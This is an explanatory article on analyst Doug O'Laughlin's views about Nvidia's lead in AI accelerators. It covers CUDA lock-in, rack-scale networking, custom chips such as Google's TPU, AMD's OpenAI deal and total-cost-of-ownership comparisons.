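# Doug O'Laughlin on Nvidia's dominance, CUDA and custom AI accelerators

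## Doug O'Laughlin and the market for AI chips

Doug O'Laughlin is a semiconductor analyst who founded the newsletter Fabricated Knowledge and is president of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and artificial intelligence. Much of his work concerns Nvidia, the largest seller of AI accelerators, which are chips that do the parallel arithmetic of AI much faster than general-purpose processors. Nvidia's accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip first developed for video games, and programmers use them through Nvidia's software platform, CUDA. O'Laughlin attributes Nvidia's lead to the combination of its hardware, software and networking. Google, Amazon and AMD offer alternatives. Whether these can weaken Nvidia's dominance matters to investors and to anyone concerned with who controls the computing power behind the most advanced AI.

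### From investing to chips

O'Laughlin came to chips as an investor. His profile on Smartkarma, an investment research platform, says he went straight from college to Bowie Capital, a Texas investment firm. There he looked for "compounders", companies that can reinvest their profits at high returns for many years. In 2018 this search led him to ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. In the Latent Space podcast interview *Claude Code for Finance + The Global Memory Shortage* (2026), he recalled that he fell in love with the company and started reading textbooks.

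O'Laughlin's thesis about Nvidia grew out of Moore's law, the pattern in which the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. While it held, computing got cheaper almost automatically, and many investors regarded chipmaking as a mature business. O'Laughlin thought the pattern was ending. He had also noticed the scaling laws, the finding that AI models improve predictably as developers give them more data and computing power. He therefore expected demand for computing to rise quickly just as easy improvements to chips ran out, which would let any company that could still make better chips charge more for them. By his account, he published this argument around 2020 in a post about OpenAI's GPT-3 model and concluded that Nvidia was pretty much the only company that would benefit.

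That was a very good call, though he was retelling it in February 2026, after it had proved right. When the Latent Space host asked which of his other ideas from that time hadn't worked out, O'Laughlin said he was happy with his long-term record and named no misses. He also said the size of Nvidia's rise still shocks him. The story is decent evidence that he saw the direction early, but weaker evidence that he can predict how far a trend will go.

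In an interview from his Fabricated Knowledge years, ChinaTalk's *Semis 101 with Asianometry and Fabricated Knowledge*, O'Laughlin said that he writes almost everything from a financial perspective, applying a "medium-level understanding" of the technology to the economics of the companies. For deeper technical primers, he reads the history first and then looks for an engineer who can explain the rest. He described Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, as the one who starts from the technology. The two met online, arguing in direct messages, because O'Laughlin felt that nobody else cared about semiconductors as much as he did.

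He most likely joined Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, in the second half of 2024. The firm's profile *Doug O’Laughlin* gives his title but no starting date. In May 2024 he was still publishing on Smartkarma under the Fabricated Knowledge name. On 14 November 2024 Stratechery, a technology business newsletter, ran a joint interview with him and Patel about "big plans for SemiAnalysis". By 22 January 2025 a podcast was introducing him as the firm's president, according to Metacast's *Doug O'Laughlin on the Semiconductor Industry Dynamics and Outlook* (2025). He kept publishing Fabricated Knowledge, which SemiAnalysis now calls a sister publication.

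### Who makes AI chips and who buys them

Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 grids of numbers takes a billion multiplications and produces a million independent results. An ordinary processor has at most a few hundred fast, flexible cores, so it calculates these results in small batches. An accelerator has thousands of simple arithmetic units that work at the same time. AI developers need accelerators both to train models and to run them for users.

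Those units are useless while they wait for data, so an accelerator also needs very fast memory close by. This is usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips right next to the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it.

Nvidia and AMD design GPUs and sell them to any buyer export rules allow. Google designs its TPU and Amazon its Trainium mainly for their own data centres, and these are called custom chips. Cloud companies get outside help with some of the design work. Broadcom, for instance, has long helped Google turn its TPU designs into chips a factory can produce.

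The factory nearly always belongs to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. On the talk show TBPN in August 2025, O'Laughlin called TSMC a monopoly and said that there was only "one foundry in the entire world" (a foundry is a factory that makes chips for outside customers). Intel and Samsung also have advanced factories, but he argued that neither was a real alternative, comparing a manufacturing process to a horse and a process design kit to a saddle. The kit is the set of rules and files that outside engineers use to lay out a chip for a particular factory. Intel's newest process was a fairly good horse, but its saddle was made of rags and only Intel's own designers knew how to use it. Samsung had a proper saddle, since outside customers had used its factories before, but a much worse horse.

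TSMC's position limits what a custom chip can do for its owner. Google can avoid paying Nvidia by designing a TPU, but it still needs space in the same factories and HBM from the same three suppliers. Dependence on TSMC also exposes the industry to trouble around Taiwan. TSMC is building factories in Arizona, but O'Laughlin pointed out in the same interview that its research stays in Taiwan. He compared the American position to leasing a car, because a war that cut the United States off from Taiwan would leave it with the old model and no way to get the next one.

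The largest buyers of AI chips are hyperscalers such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, which operate the biggest data-centre fleets. Smaller and newer companies known as neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, buy accelerators to rent them out. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their computing power from hyperscalers or neoclouds. A hyperscaler has to choose between renting its accelerators to customers and keeping them for its own products, and the choice can be expensive. In *Claude Code is the Inflection Point*, O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos (2026) quoted Microsoft telling investors that growth at Azure, its cloud business, would have been over 40% if Azure had received every GPU that came online in the previous two quarters. Microsoft had instead given some of them to its Copilot assistants and its own researchers.

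### Why high margins tempt buyers to design their own

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the product. At a gross margin of 75%, roughly what Nvidia has reported during the AI boom, a chip that sells for $100 costs $25 to make. The other $75 has to cover research, software and sales staff before any of it is profit. A customer that spends $10 billion a year at that margin is paying $7.5 billion more than the chips cost to make, and at some point it will ask whether it could design its own.

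Suppose, using invented numbers, that Nvidia charges $100 for a chip that costs $25 to make. A customer designs a chip that does the same work and also costs $25 to make, and a partner such as Broadcom charges another $25 for its help. The customer now pays $50 instead of $100. If the design team and the software cost $2 billion a year, the project breaks even once the new chip replaces $4 billion a year of purchases from Nvidia. The hyperscalers spend far more than that and almost nobody else does, which is why custom chips come from them.

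The customer saves money only if its own chip performs about as well as Nvidia's. If it needs two of its own chips to replace each Nvidia chip, it pays $100 again and has twice as many chips to house and cool. The $2 billion has then bought nothing except perhaps a better bargaining position.

Comparing chips properly also requires their total cost of ownership (TCO) and utilisation. TCO is the full cost of buying, housing, powering and running hardware over its life. Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that a real workload achieves. It is never close to 100%, because the arithmetic units spend time waiting for memory, the network or badly arranged software.

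Take two chips with the same peak speed, say 1,000 units (these figures are invented too):

| | TCO | Utilisation | Useful speed | Cost per useful unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established chip | $50,000 | 40% | 400 | $125 |
| Cheaper rival | $35,000 | 25% | 250 | $140 |

The rival chip costs 30% less over its life but is still the worse buy. Much of the argument about CUDA is about utilisation, meaning how much of a chip's speed ordinary engineers can get out of it and how long that takes them. A rival's customers can close the gap if they have enough good programmers, as the hyperscalers do. Breakdowns also add to the cost. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?*, a SemiAnalysis article listed by the newsletter directory Reletter, includes downtime in a cluster's total cost of ownership because the owner keeps paying for machines that have stopped working.

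### What SemiAnalysis sells

Patel started SemiAnalysis alone in 2020, according to SemiAnalysis' profile *Dylan Patel*. The company is best known for its newsletter, but it also sells consulting, custom research and industry models, which are large, regularly updated forecasts. One covers data centre construction and includes more than 6,500 structures. Another estimates what AI companies earn from running their models and uses that to estimate how many accelerators they will need.

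The SemiAnalysis model most relevant to Nvidia's lead is the one that forecasts shipments of accelerators and HBM. SemiAnalysis says it covers Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and others, with figures for more than 60 customers. Its analysts estimate what equipment the manufacturers need, how many silicon wafers they will start and how much packaging they have ordered (packaging is the step that joins the processor to its memory). From this they work out how many accelerators can be made, and from that the revenue of each company in the supply chain. The method can detect a change before the companies involved announce it. It is less useful for predicting prices, which a seller can cut at any time, and competition from custom chips would probably affect prices first.

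It matters who pays for SemiAnalysis' forecasts. *Bridging the Gap Between Business and the World’s Most Important Industry* advertises the firm's services to both institutional investors and companies across the semiconductor industry. Customers who pay for a forecast about Trainium or the TPU may therefore own shares that it affects, and a company that an article portrays favorably or unfavorably may be a current or potential client. SemiAnalysis also has a general interest in AI investment growing, because more people then need advice on where to invest.

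None of this shows that any particular forecast is slanted, and SemiAnalysis has some incentive to be accurate, since a fund that loses money on bad numbers will presumably stop buying them. The company also monitors its employees' trading accounts and restricts their dealing in chip and AI securities, according to its *Compliance Policies*. It says its research practices meet the standards of FINRA, which oversees American brokers, though it isn't a member. Rules on staff trading don't address clients' interests, however, so readers have to allow for those themselves.

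Outsiders often can't check the work, which is the bigger practical problem. The free part of an article partly advertises the paid models. *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* forecast that Anthropic would grow far faster than OpenAI, and it sent readers to two products that SemiAnalysis sells for the underlying numbers. To their credit, O'Laughlin and colleagues also admitted there that the firm had recently been wrong to predict that Microsoft's revenue would accelerate. Interviews also bring in business. On TBPN in February 2026, after a host joked about how many podcasts Patel should do to hit a sales target, O'Laughlin imagined an AI agent that would count the enquiries arriving the day after each appearance and work out how many became customers.

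### Whose view is whose

O'Laughlin is the president of SemiAnalysis, but he doesn't write everything the firm publishes. Its *Archive* lists him first on an August 2025 article about GPT-5 and advertising. Three weeks later, the firm published a long article on Amazon's Trainium that bears much more directly on Nvidia's position. That article is credited to Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros, Dylan Patel, AJ Kourabi and Myron Xie, so quoting it as O'Laughlin's opinion would be a mistake.

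Only what O'Laughlin said in interviews or published under his name alone, chiefly at Fabricated Knowledge, counts as his own view. Articles he co-signed count as joint views, because a shared byline doesn't show who wrote which sentence. They include several on Nvidia's competition, among them a 2025 piece on Huawei's answer to one of Nvidia's largest systems. Work without his name on it is attributed to SemiAnalysis and the colleagues who signed it. He sometimes distinguishes his own views from the firm's. Discussing Intel on TBPN, he said that he and the firm both thought selling Intel's factories would be a mistake, then added that he personally believed the factories and the chip-design business need to be separate.

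His spoken remarks also need some care, since many of them circulate as machine-made transcripts or summaries. In two transcripts of the Latent Space interview, the same sentence about AI spending has "one quadrillion dollars" in one and $1,000,000,000, a millionth as much, in the other. A machine-made summary of the interview also wrongly calls him a co-founder of SemiAnalysis. TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis* reduces whole interviews to headlines. In one, O'Laughlin calls Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the most magical moment in technology since the Game Boy. He may well have said so, but a headline like that is not a substitute for the recording.

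## 2023 to 2024: hardware, software and networking as barriers to rivals

In July 2023, weeks after Nvidia's market value first passed a trillion dollars, O'Laughlin explained the company's lead in a ChinaTalk interview, *Why Nvidia Keeps Winning* (Schneider and Hauser, 2023). He called Nvidia a "three-headed hydra". The heads are the GPU, the CUDA software with the code that programmers have tuned for it, and the networking and systems that make thousands of GPUs work as a single machine. He thought a rival had to beat Nvidia on all three at once while Nvidia kept improving each, and that most companies were lucky if they could compete on one.

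He also ranked the heads from smallest to largest as software, hardware and networking, but didn't say what he was measuring. If he meant the size of Nvidia's advantage, the ranking is unusual, since people who talk about Nvidia's moat usually mean CUDA. It would also make his account harder to refute, because arguments that CUDA is losing its hold would apply only to the smallest of the three advantages.

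### Why good chips weren't enough

Nvidia spent its early years making graphics cards for games. A high-definition screen has about two million pixels, and the card must calculate each one's colour many times a second. These calculations barely depend on one another, and many of them are matrix multiplications, so a chip built for games turned out to suit neural networks too. O'Laughlin attributed this match to both luck and foresight. Games gave Nvidia a profitable market for parallel chips, and Jensen Huang, its chief executive, spent the 2010s arguing that other kinds of computing would need them.

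By 2023 several start-ups had designed chips only for AI. O'Laughlin judged that they had matched Nvidia on hardware but lost to it on software, because each new kind of problem required new code and they had to write all of it themselves. Many had also bet on convolutional networks, the image-recognition models that dominated AI in the mid-2010s. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, then displaced those networks, but GPUs were flexible enough to run both.

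Google's experience suggests that specialisation alone didn't cause the start-ups to fail. An investment newsletter article, MBI Deep Dives' *The ASIC-GPU Standoff*, quotes a Google paper on the history of the TPU. According to the paper, the basic design of the second TPU has lasted through the later generations, although sceptics had warned that a chip tailored to AI would soon be out of date. Google announced that chip in May 2017, a month before its researchers published the transformer. Google is judging its own work, but the claim is easy to believe because it trains its Gemini models on later versions of the chip. Google also had a large software team and plenty of its own work to run on the chips. The start-ups had neither, which fits O'Laughlin's account fairly well.

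### How CUDA locks users in

A processor carries out the instructions in an ordinary program mostly in order. To use a GPU, a programmer has to break the work into thousands of pieces that can run at the same time. CUDA, which Nvidia released in 2007, provides the tools for this. The programmer writes a short function, called a kernel, that describes the work for one piece, and the GPU runs many copies of it on different data. A kernel for adding two lists of a million numbers, for example, only has to describe one addition.

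Getting the right answer this way is fairly easy, but getting it quickly is much harder. When a GPU multiplies two 1,000-by-1,000 grids, each of the million results depends on one row and one column, or 2,000 numbers. If the program fetches these from memory separately for every result, it makes two billion fetches, and the arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting. A better kernel calculates a 32-by-32 block of results together. These 1,024 results share 32 rows and 32 columns, so the kernel fetches 64,000 numbers instead of about two million.

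A larger block would save more, but the shared numbers have to fit in a small, fast memory beside the arithmetic units. The size of that memory differs between chips, so the best kernel for one chip can be slow on another.

Most AI researchers never do this work because Nvidia's engineers have done it for them in libraries such as cuBLAS, which multiplies matrices, and NCCL, which moves data between GPUs. Researchers usually write in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls these libraries in the background.

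O'Laughlin's account of the lock-in begins with Huang, who by about 2010 was giving researchers GPUs and CUDA so that they would learn to solve their problems on GPUs and tune their own libraries for that hardware. CUDA is free, but it runs only on Nvidia's chips. After a decade of this, a new researcher found that most of the useful code was already written for Nvidia GPUs, and anything they added made Nvidia an easier choice for the next researcher.

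A developer leaving Nvidia may be able to run standard PyTorch code on another company's chip with few changes, but has to rewrite custom kernels, then retune the program and check that it still gives the right answers. In April 2026, Huang described another difficulty to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (not Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis) in the interview *Jensen Huang*. When something breaks, developers want to be confident that the fault is in their own code and not in the large body of code underneath it. They can't be confident of that on a less widely used platform, and a small team could easily spend more on engineers' time than it saves on chips.

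### Making thousands of chips work as one

O'Laughlin compared a large AI model to a pizza too big for any oven. The cook has to cut it into slices, bake each one in a different oven and put them back together. Nvidia often bases its comparisons on a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 3.6 terabytes. The H100, Nvidia's main AI chip in 2023, had 80 gigabytes of memory, so a developer would need 45 H100s just to store the model and several times as many to train it.

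GPUs have to exchange partial results many times during each step of training, so if the links between them are slow, GPUs that cost $40,000 each sit idle. Nvidia connects nearby GPUs with its own high-speed link, NVLink. For longer distances, it sells networking equipment that came largely from its $7 billion purchase of Mellanox. Michael Kagan, who co-founded Mellanox and became Nvidia's chief technology officer, argued in Sequoia's *Nvidia CTO Michael Kagan* that an AI system's efficiency depends on its network as well as its computing power. O'Laughlin thought the AI chip start-ups had no good answer to Nvidia's networking. He said a buyer of an unproven chip had to troubleshoot it, whereas 10,000 Nvidia GPUs would "work out of the box".

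He saw the American export controls of October 2022 as an example. They still allowed Nvidia to sell China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, but he thought Chinese companies couldn't build the largest models without better networking. He found it hard to imagine them competing in language models at all. This was a bad prediction, because in December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model competitive with the leading American ones, after training it on about 2,000 H800s. DeepSeek's engineers had arranged the work so that the GPUs kept calculating while data moved between them. Good software can evidently make up for some missing bandwidth, which the image of three separate heads doesn't really allow for.

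In March 2024 Nvidia announced the GB200 NVL72, a rack-scale system, or cabinet of accelerators, processors and network links designed and sold as one computer. Joshi's *Blackwell Pod Brings Exascale to a Rack* describes 18 servers, each with four Blackwell GPUs. NVLink connects all 72 GPUs, whereas the previous generation normally connected eight. Nvidia says each GPU can exchange 1.8 terabytes a second with the others, 14 times as much as over PCIe, the standard connection inside a server.

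The need for short cables explains much of the design. At these speeds, a copper cable works over only about a metre or two, according to an article excerpted in Slashdot's *AI Ambition is Pushing Copper To Its Breaking Point*. Optical links reach much further but use more power, and Huang said they would have added 20 kilowatts to the rack. Nvidia therefore packed the GPUs close enough together to use copper, which concentrates so much heat that the rack needs liquid cooling.

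An essay from 2024 builds a general theory on this. It is very probably O'Laughlin's, from Fabricated Knowledge, but the copy on the Chinese chatbot Kimi's website, in *数据中心新Moore定律* ("The New Moore's Law for Data Centres"), is unsigned, so it is weaker evidence of his views than the interview. The essay's author treats the rack as the new chip. Under Moore's law, chipmakers improved their products by shrinking them, because moving data a shorter distance takes less time and energy. As further shrinking got harder, Nvidia could get similar gains by moving whole GPUs closer together.

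The essay's rule is to use the cheapest bandwidth first. A designer should put as much memory as possible beside the processor, then connect as many GPUs as possible with copper, and only then pay for optics and a wider network. The author expected plenty of room for growth within the rack. The GB200 rack drew 120 kilowatts, twice as much as its predecessor, and Andy Bechtolsheim, a co-founder of the networking company Arista, had said that liquid cooling could handle more than 300. If this is right, the competition that mattered was inside the rack, and the usual comparison of Nvidia's InfiniBand networks with Ethernet was irrelevant.

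O'Laughlin also thought that Nvidia had moved first and that the hyperscalers probably hadn't fully foreseen its plan. At least one of them, Google, had been doing something similar for years. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) wrote in *Vera Rubin*, a SemiAnalysis article that doesn't list O'Laughlin as an author, that Google's TPU was at rack scale even before the GB200 and that Amazon and AMD were catching up. In Sequoia's 2026 interview *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel said NVLink could connect 72 GPUs, while Google's network could connect about 8,000 TPUs. But Google's network has no switches, so data may have to pass through other chips to reach its destination. The better network depends on the model.

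Nvidia's newer systems also fit the "out of the box" description less well. Patel, Chu and Tseng (2024) warned in *GB200 Hardware Architecture*, another SemiAnalysis article without O'Laughlin's name, that the apparently standard rack came in dozens of variants and was much more complex to deploy than earlier systems. Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, still put Nvidia years ahead in mass-market accelerators and software, but thought that growing complexity and fragility were reducing the value of its new hardware. Buyers need strong engineering teams to handle these problems, and companies with such teams are also the most likely to manage without Nvidia.

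### Google as the only real rival

When Schneider asked about competitors in 2023, O'Laughlin said that Google was the only real one. Google had the TPU, its own network and XLA, the software that turns a model into instructions for the TPU. It also had its own AI models and consumer products, which made its stack more complete than Nvidia's. But he said that Google didn't sell all this as a product. Google had, however, rented TPUs to its cloud customers since 2018, although it didn't offer them TPUs for their own data centres until later.

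O'Laughlin's choice of rival has held up well. In 2026, Dwarkesh Patel told Huang that Google and Anthropic had trained Gemini and Claude, arguably two of the world's top three models, on TPUs. But Anthropic also complicates the hydra theory, because O'Laughlin had cited it in 2023 as a company about to spend billions of dollars on GPUs.

Huang attributed Nvidia's loss of so much of Anthropic's business to rivals' investments, not to hardware, software or networking. He said Google and Amazon had made huge early investments in Anthropic, which used their computing power in return. Nvidia couldn't invest on that scale, and Huang called his failure to see the need for it a mistake. He would naturally prefer this explanation to one in which the TPU was better value. But if he is even partly right, a rival with enough money can get around Nvidia's technical advantages by financing the customer.

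### Whether CUDA's advantage will last

CUDA's lock-in is strongest for people whose time is better spent on things other than rewriting kernels, but Nvidia's largest customers can hire others to rewrite them. Dwarkesh Patel pointed out to Huang that five hyperscalers provided about 60% of Nvidia's revenue and had the resources to write their own kernels. OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia's GPUs, but it has developed Triton, a kernel-writing language that can also produce code for other companies' chips.

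Huang replied that most of the GPUs in those companies' clouds serve outside customers. He said there are tens of thousands of AI companies, and that a new one will choose the platform with the most software and the largest installed base. Several hundred million Nvidia GPUs are in use, and every major cloud offers them. This updates O'Laughlin's argument about the ecosystem. Patel objected that a few big AI labs do most of the outside renting, and that they can also afford to make other chips work. Huang rejected the premise but gave no breakdown of rentals by customer. If a handful of labs use most of the capacity, CUDA protects much less of Nvidia's revenue than one would expect from its number of users.

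AI is also making it easier to switch away from Nvidia. MBI Deep Dives argues that CUDA exists to help human programmers use a complicated chip. A sufficiently capable AI wouldn't need CUDA, on this argument, because it could write machine code directly for a GPU, a TPU or a chip it had just designed. AI is well suited to writing kernels because a computer can check whether a kernel's output is right and measure how fast it runs. Dylan Patel said that the software moat was already "at least partially disentangled" because models had become so good at coding. This weakens O'Laughlin's explanation of why the start-ups failed, or at least dates it, because a start-up with a good chip in 2026 needs far fewer people to write the software for it.

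Huang responded that nobody knows Nvidia's chips as well as Nvidia does. He compared them to Formula 1 cars, which many people can drive at 100 miles an hour but few can push to the limit. Nvidia assigns engineers to the leading AI labs, and he said that they often make a lab's software two or three times as fast. That supports O'Laughlin's view that Nvidia sells a complete product and not just a chip. It is weaker evidence that CUDA locks customers in, because it means that some of the world's best programmers, with all of Nvidia's libraries, were still getting half the possible speed or less. They lacked expertise, which AI can increasingly supply for any chip. Huang said that Nvidia also uses "a ton of AI" to write its own kernels, but a rival with worse software has more to gain from the same help.

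He was more persuasive on programmability. He estimated that transistor improvements added only about 25% a year, so large gains had to come from new algorithms. A researcher who invents a different attention mechanism (the part of a transformer that relates words to one another) or mixes two kinds of model needs a chip that can run it. O'Laughlin had made much the same argument about start-ups that bet on convolutional networks. It is plausible that new ideas are easier to try on a GPU first, even if a company later moves the successful ones to cheaper hardware. The TPU's long life counts against the stronger claim that specialised chips keep proving unsuited to the next big idea.

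Dylan Patel thinks that what people call the CUDA moat now has little to do with CUDA. He attributes the lock-in to open models, which anyone can download and run. Many of the best come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which design them for GPUs. DeepSeek's V3, for instance, is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning it contains many small networks and uses only a few for each word. DeepSeek chose the dimensions of these networks to suit Nvidia's Hopper chips. Patel said TPUs are excellent at other work but "suck at running DeepSeek".

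The dimensions of a model's matrices can greatly affect how efficiently a chip runs it. Suppose a chip multiplies matrices in blocks 256 columns wide. A matrix with 512 columns fills two blocks, but one with 320 columns also needs two and leaves most of the second empty. The chip takes as long to process 320 columns as 512, so it wastes 37.5% of its capacity on the smaller matrix. Rewriting the kernel may recover part of the loss, but the dimensions are part of the model, and changing them generally requires retraining it.

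Companies that rent out open models or adapt them for customers therefore buy Nvidia GPUs without caring about CUDA. In 2023 O'Laughlin described how people optimise around a product and later users inherit their choices. The same thing happens here, but through the models themselves rather than software libraries. This can also work against Nvidia. Patel said that Google's and Anthropic's models were developing in a way that could make training them on GPUs a terrible decision, and that Google could draw other users to TPUs by releasing really good open models. Developers can also design a model for more than one chip. Patel said that DeepSeek shaped its V4 model for both Huawei's accelerator and Nvidia's Blackwell.

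## 2025: Google, Amazon and AMD compete with Nvidia on price

On 6 October 2025 AMD announced that OpenAI would buy enough of its accelerators to draw six gigawatts of power. O'Laughlin discussed the deal on TBPN the same day. He thought AMD had caught up quite a bit in the past year but was "still in fourth place", and confirmed to a host that he meant behind Nvidia, Google's TPU and even Amazon's Trainium. He was probably ranking them by sales, though he didn't say so. He expected about $20 billion of revenue from the deal, mostly in 2027, and called that "peanuts" compared with everyone else's numbers.

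The hosts also asked whether OpenAI could now leave CUDA more easily. They had heard that GPT-5 still used the same underlying model as its predecessors. If so, OpenAI could spend perhaps $100 million on rewriting its kernels for AMD and use them for years. O'Laughlin doubted it, though he would have agreed if not for reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer. Those steps add to the text the model has to keep in memory, and a large model then has to run across several servers at once, which he called very challenging. For running smaller models, he saw little difference between the companies' chips. His objection was mostly about making many chips work together, which fits his 2023 view that networking was a bigger advantage for Nvidia than software.

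### AMD pays its customer in shares

AMD gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. According to the Wall Street Journal report that TBPN's hosts read out, the warrants cover up to 160 million shares, about 10% of AMD, at one cent each. OpenAI receives them in batches if it deploys the chips and AMD's share price rises. The last batch requires a share price of $600, roughly three times the price on the day of the announcement.

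O'Laughlin described this as a "buy one, get one" offer in which a customer buys $40 billion of chips and gets $20 billion of shares free. That would be a 50% discount, but the actual discount depends on AMD's share price. All 160 million shares would be worth $20 billion at $125 each, $32 billion at $200 and $96 billion at $600. If AMD's chips disappoint, OpenAI may get very little.

The discount leaves AMD's other shareholders owning a smaller part of the company. They didn't seem to mind, since the shares opened 33% higher that morning. O'Laughlin said he was a lot more excited about Helios, AMD's next rack-scale system, than about its current products, mostly because of the "ginormous discount".

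### What a TPU costs

Google was competing on price more directly. Anthropic had agreed to take up to one million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs (Ironwood). SemiAnalysis estimated the deal's terms that November in *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025). The byline also includes nine unnamed authors, so it is safest to treat the study as the firm's view rather than O'Laughlin's.

The study estimates that Anthropic would buy 400,000 TPUs from Broadcom in finished racks for about $10 billion, or $25,000 a chip. It would rent the other 600,000 from Google's cloud for about $42 billion. The study puts the rent at $1.60 an hour per chip, or about $14,000 a year, so $42 billion would pay for five years. The rent also covers the building, the electricity and Google's profit.

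The study estimates that a TPU's total cost of ownership (TCO) is about 44% lower for Google than that of a GPU in Nvidia's GB200 system. Google pays Broadcom a high margin on the TPU itself, but Nvidia earns its margin on the whole system, including the processors, switches and cables. Outside customers also pay Google's margin, so their TCO is up to 30% below the GB200's.

An outside customer pays 30% less for a TPU than for a GB200 and gets about 10% less peak speed. Each unit of peak speed therefore costs about 22% less (0.70 / 0.90 = 0.78), as long as both chips achieve the same utilisation. If the GPU runs at 30% utilisation, the TPU breaks even at about 23% (0.78 × 30%).

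Patel and colleagues report a much larger saving of 52% for Anthropic. They compare the TPU with the newer and more expensive GB300, and they assume that Anthropic will achieve 40% utilisation on TPUs against 30% on the GB300. They calculate that the TPU would break even at 19% utilisation, which implies a saving of only about 37% if utilisation were equal. The GB300 also has 288 gigabytes of memory, far more than the TPU, and a comparison of training speed does not include that advantage.

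They have a reason to expect higher utilisation. Nvidia and AMD calculate peak speed at a clock rate that their chips can't sustain without drawing too much power. Even in tests designed to get the most out of the hardware, Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs reached only between 70% and 80% of the advertised figure. Google used most of its TPUs itself, so it had less reason to exaggerate their speed. Still, the 40% figure was a forecast of what Anthropic's engineers could achieve.

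The calculation also leaves out the cost of switching. Anthropic's 600,000 rented TPUs cost $8.4 billion a year, about $2.4 billion less than GB200s with the same total peak speed. If an engineer who can write good TPU kernels costs $1 million a year, that saving would pay for 2,400 of them. A start-up that rents 100 TPUs at the same price saves about $400,000 a year, less than the cost of one engineer. It would probably also have to pay more than $1.60 an hour, because Google probably gave Anthropic an unusually good price, according to the study. Outsiders also found it hard to work out why a program was failing, because Google had not released the code of its TPU compiler.

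Smaller customers can still save money on some jobs. *Fine-Tuning and Serving Gemma 4 31B on Google Cloud TPU* (2026) compares older TPUs with Nvidia GPUs at Google's list prices. Adapting one of Google's open models to a new task cost $56 on TPUs and $119 on GPUs. Running the adapted model cost almost the same on both, at $21.52 an hour on TPUs and $22.12 on GPUs. The total cost on TPUs was 45% lower after an hour of use but only 12% lower after a day. The paper gives the larger advantage for a full day, but that doesn't match its own figures. With long texts, each word of output cost about 41% less on TPUs.

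### Investment instead of a price cut

The TPUv7 study also claims that OpenAI saved about 30% on all its Nvidia hardware before deploying any TPUs. According to the study, OpenAI could threaten to buy TPUs, and Nvidia responded by investing in OpenAI. In September 2025 the two companies signed a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest $100 billion over several years, which OpenAI planned to spend on Nvidia chips.

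Nvidia can invest in a customer instead of cutting its prices. Suppose OpenAI buys $100 of chips that cost Nvidia $25 to make. If Nvidia cuts the price to $70, its gross margin falls from 75% to 64%. If it keeps the price at $100 and buys $30 of new OpenAI shares, OpenAI still needs only $70 from other sources, but Nvidia's reported margin stays at 75%. Patel and colleagues think Nvidia chose to invest because a falling margin would have caused "widespread investor panic".

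The 30% saving is doubtful, however, because OpenAI has to give up shares to get the money. If those shares are worth $30, OpenAI has raised $30 from an investor and still paid full price for its chips. It gets a discount only if Nvidia pays too much for the shares, or if no other investor would have offered such good terms.

O'Laughlin had drawn almost the opposite conclusion on TBPN. AMD had to give away shares to win OpenAI's order, while Nvidia was getting shares in OpenAI. He called this "the discount and the premium" and said the difference was due to Nvidia's better chip. The two views are compatible, since Nvidia could be strong enough to get shares for its investment and still worried enough to invest. But O'Laughlin found supplier financing on this scale "a little scary", while the TPUv7 study calls the criticism that Nvidia was propping up a circular economy "misplaced".

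Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a different reason for investing in AI labs in an April 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said the labs needed more money than venture capitalists would provide, and that when he invested in one lab he invested in all of them. If so, OpenAI's threat to buy TPUs can't be the whole explanation. By then, press reports put Nvidia's investments at up to $30 billion in OpenAI and $10 billion in Anthropic. Any discount that depended on the $100 billion originally planned for OpenAI would have been much smaller.

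### Huang's challenge to his rivals

Huang also denied that the alternatives were cheaper, saying that no other platform had a better ratio of performance to TCO. He challenged Google and Amazon to prove otherwise on InferenceMAX, SemiAnalysis' public benchmark of how cheaply chips run AI models. "TPU won't come, Trainium won't come," he said. He argued that custom chips save little because design partners such as Broadcom have margins of about 65%, compared with Nvidia's 70%. At those margins, a chip that costs $30 to make sells for $100 from Nvidia and $86 from the partner, a saving of only 14%. But this comparison covers only the chips, and the TPUv7 study found that much of Google's saving came from the rest of the system.

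Google did take part later that year. In September 2026, Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) published the first independent Ironwood results on the benchmark, by then called InferenceX, in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*. They ran Qwen3.5, a large open model from Alibaba, on Ironwood and on two Blackwell GPUs, the B200 and B300. All three chips used 8-bit numbers and the same method of serving users. At 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second per user, a million tokens cost $0.181 on Ironwood, $0.222 on the B200 and $0.276 on the B300.

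The TPU was usually slower than the GPUs, and its advantage was its lower hourly price. It did best when serving many users slowly, producing 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200. Users then waited an average of 5.4 seconds for the first token, compared with 3.8 on the B200. At some response times the B200 was cheaper.

Nvidia stayed ahead in two important cases. Blackwell has hardware for 4-bit calculations, which are faster but somewhat lower the quality of answers, and Ironwood doesn't. Nvidia's GB300 rack also gains from disaggregated serving, in which one group of chips processes prompts and another generates answers. At medium response times, it delivered about 30% more performance per dollar than TPUs that did both jobs on the same chips. Google's software for outside customers couldn't yet split the work efficiently, but Ibarra and colleagues expected the gap to close within months.

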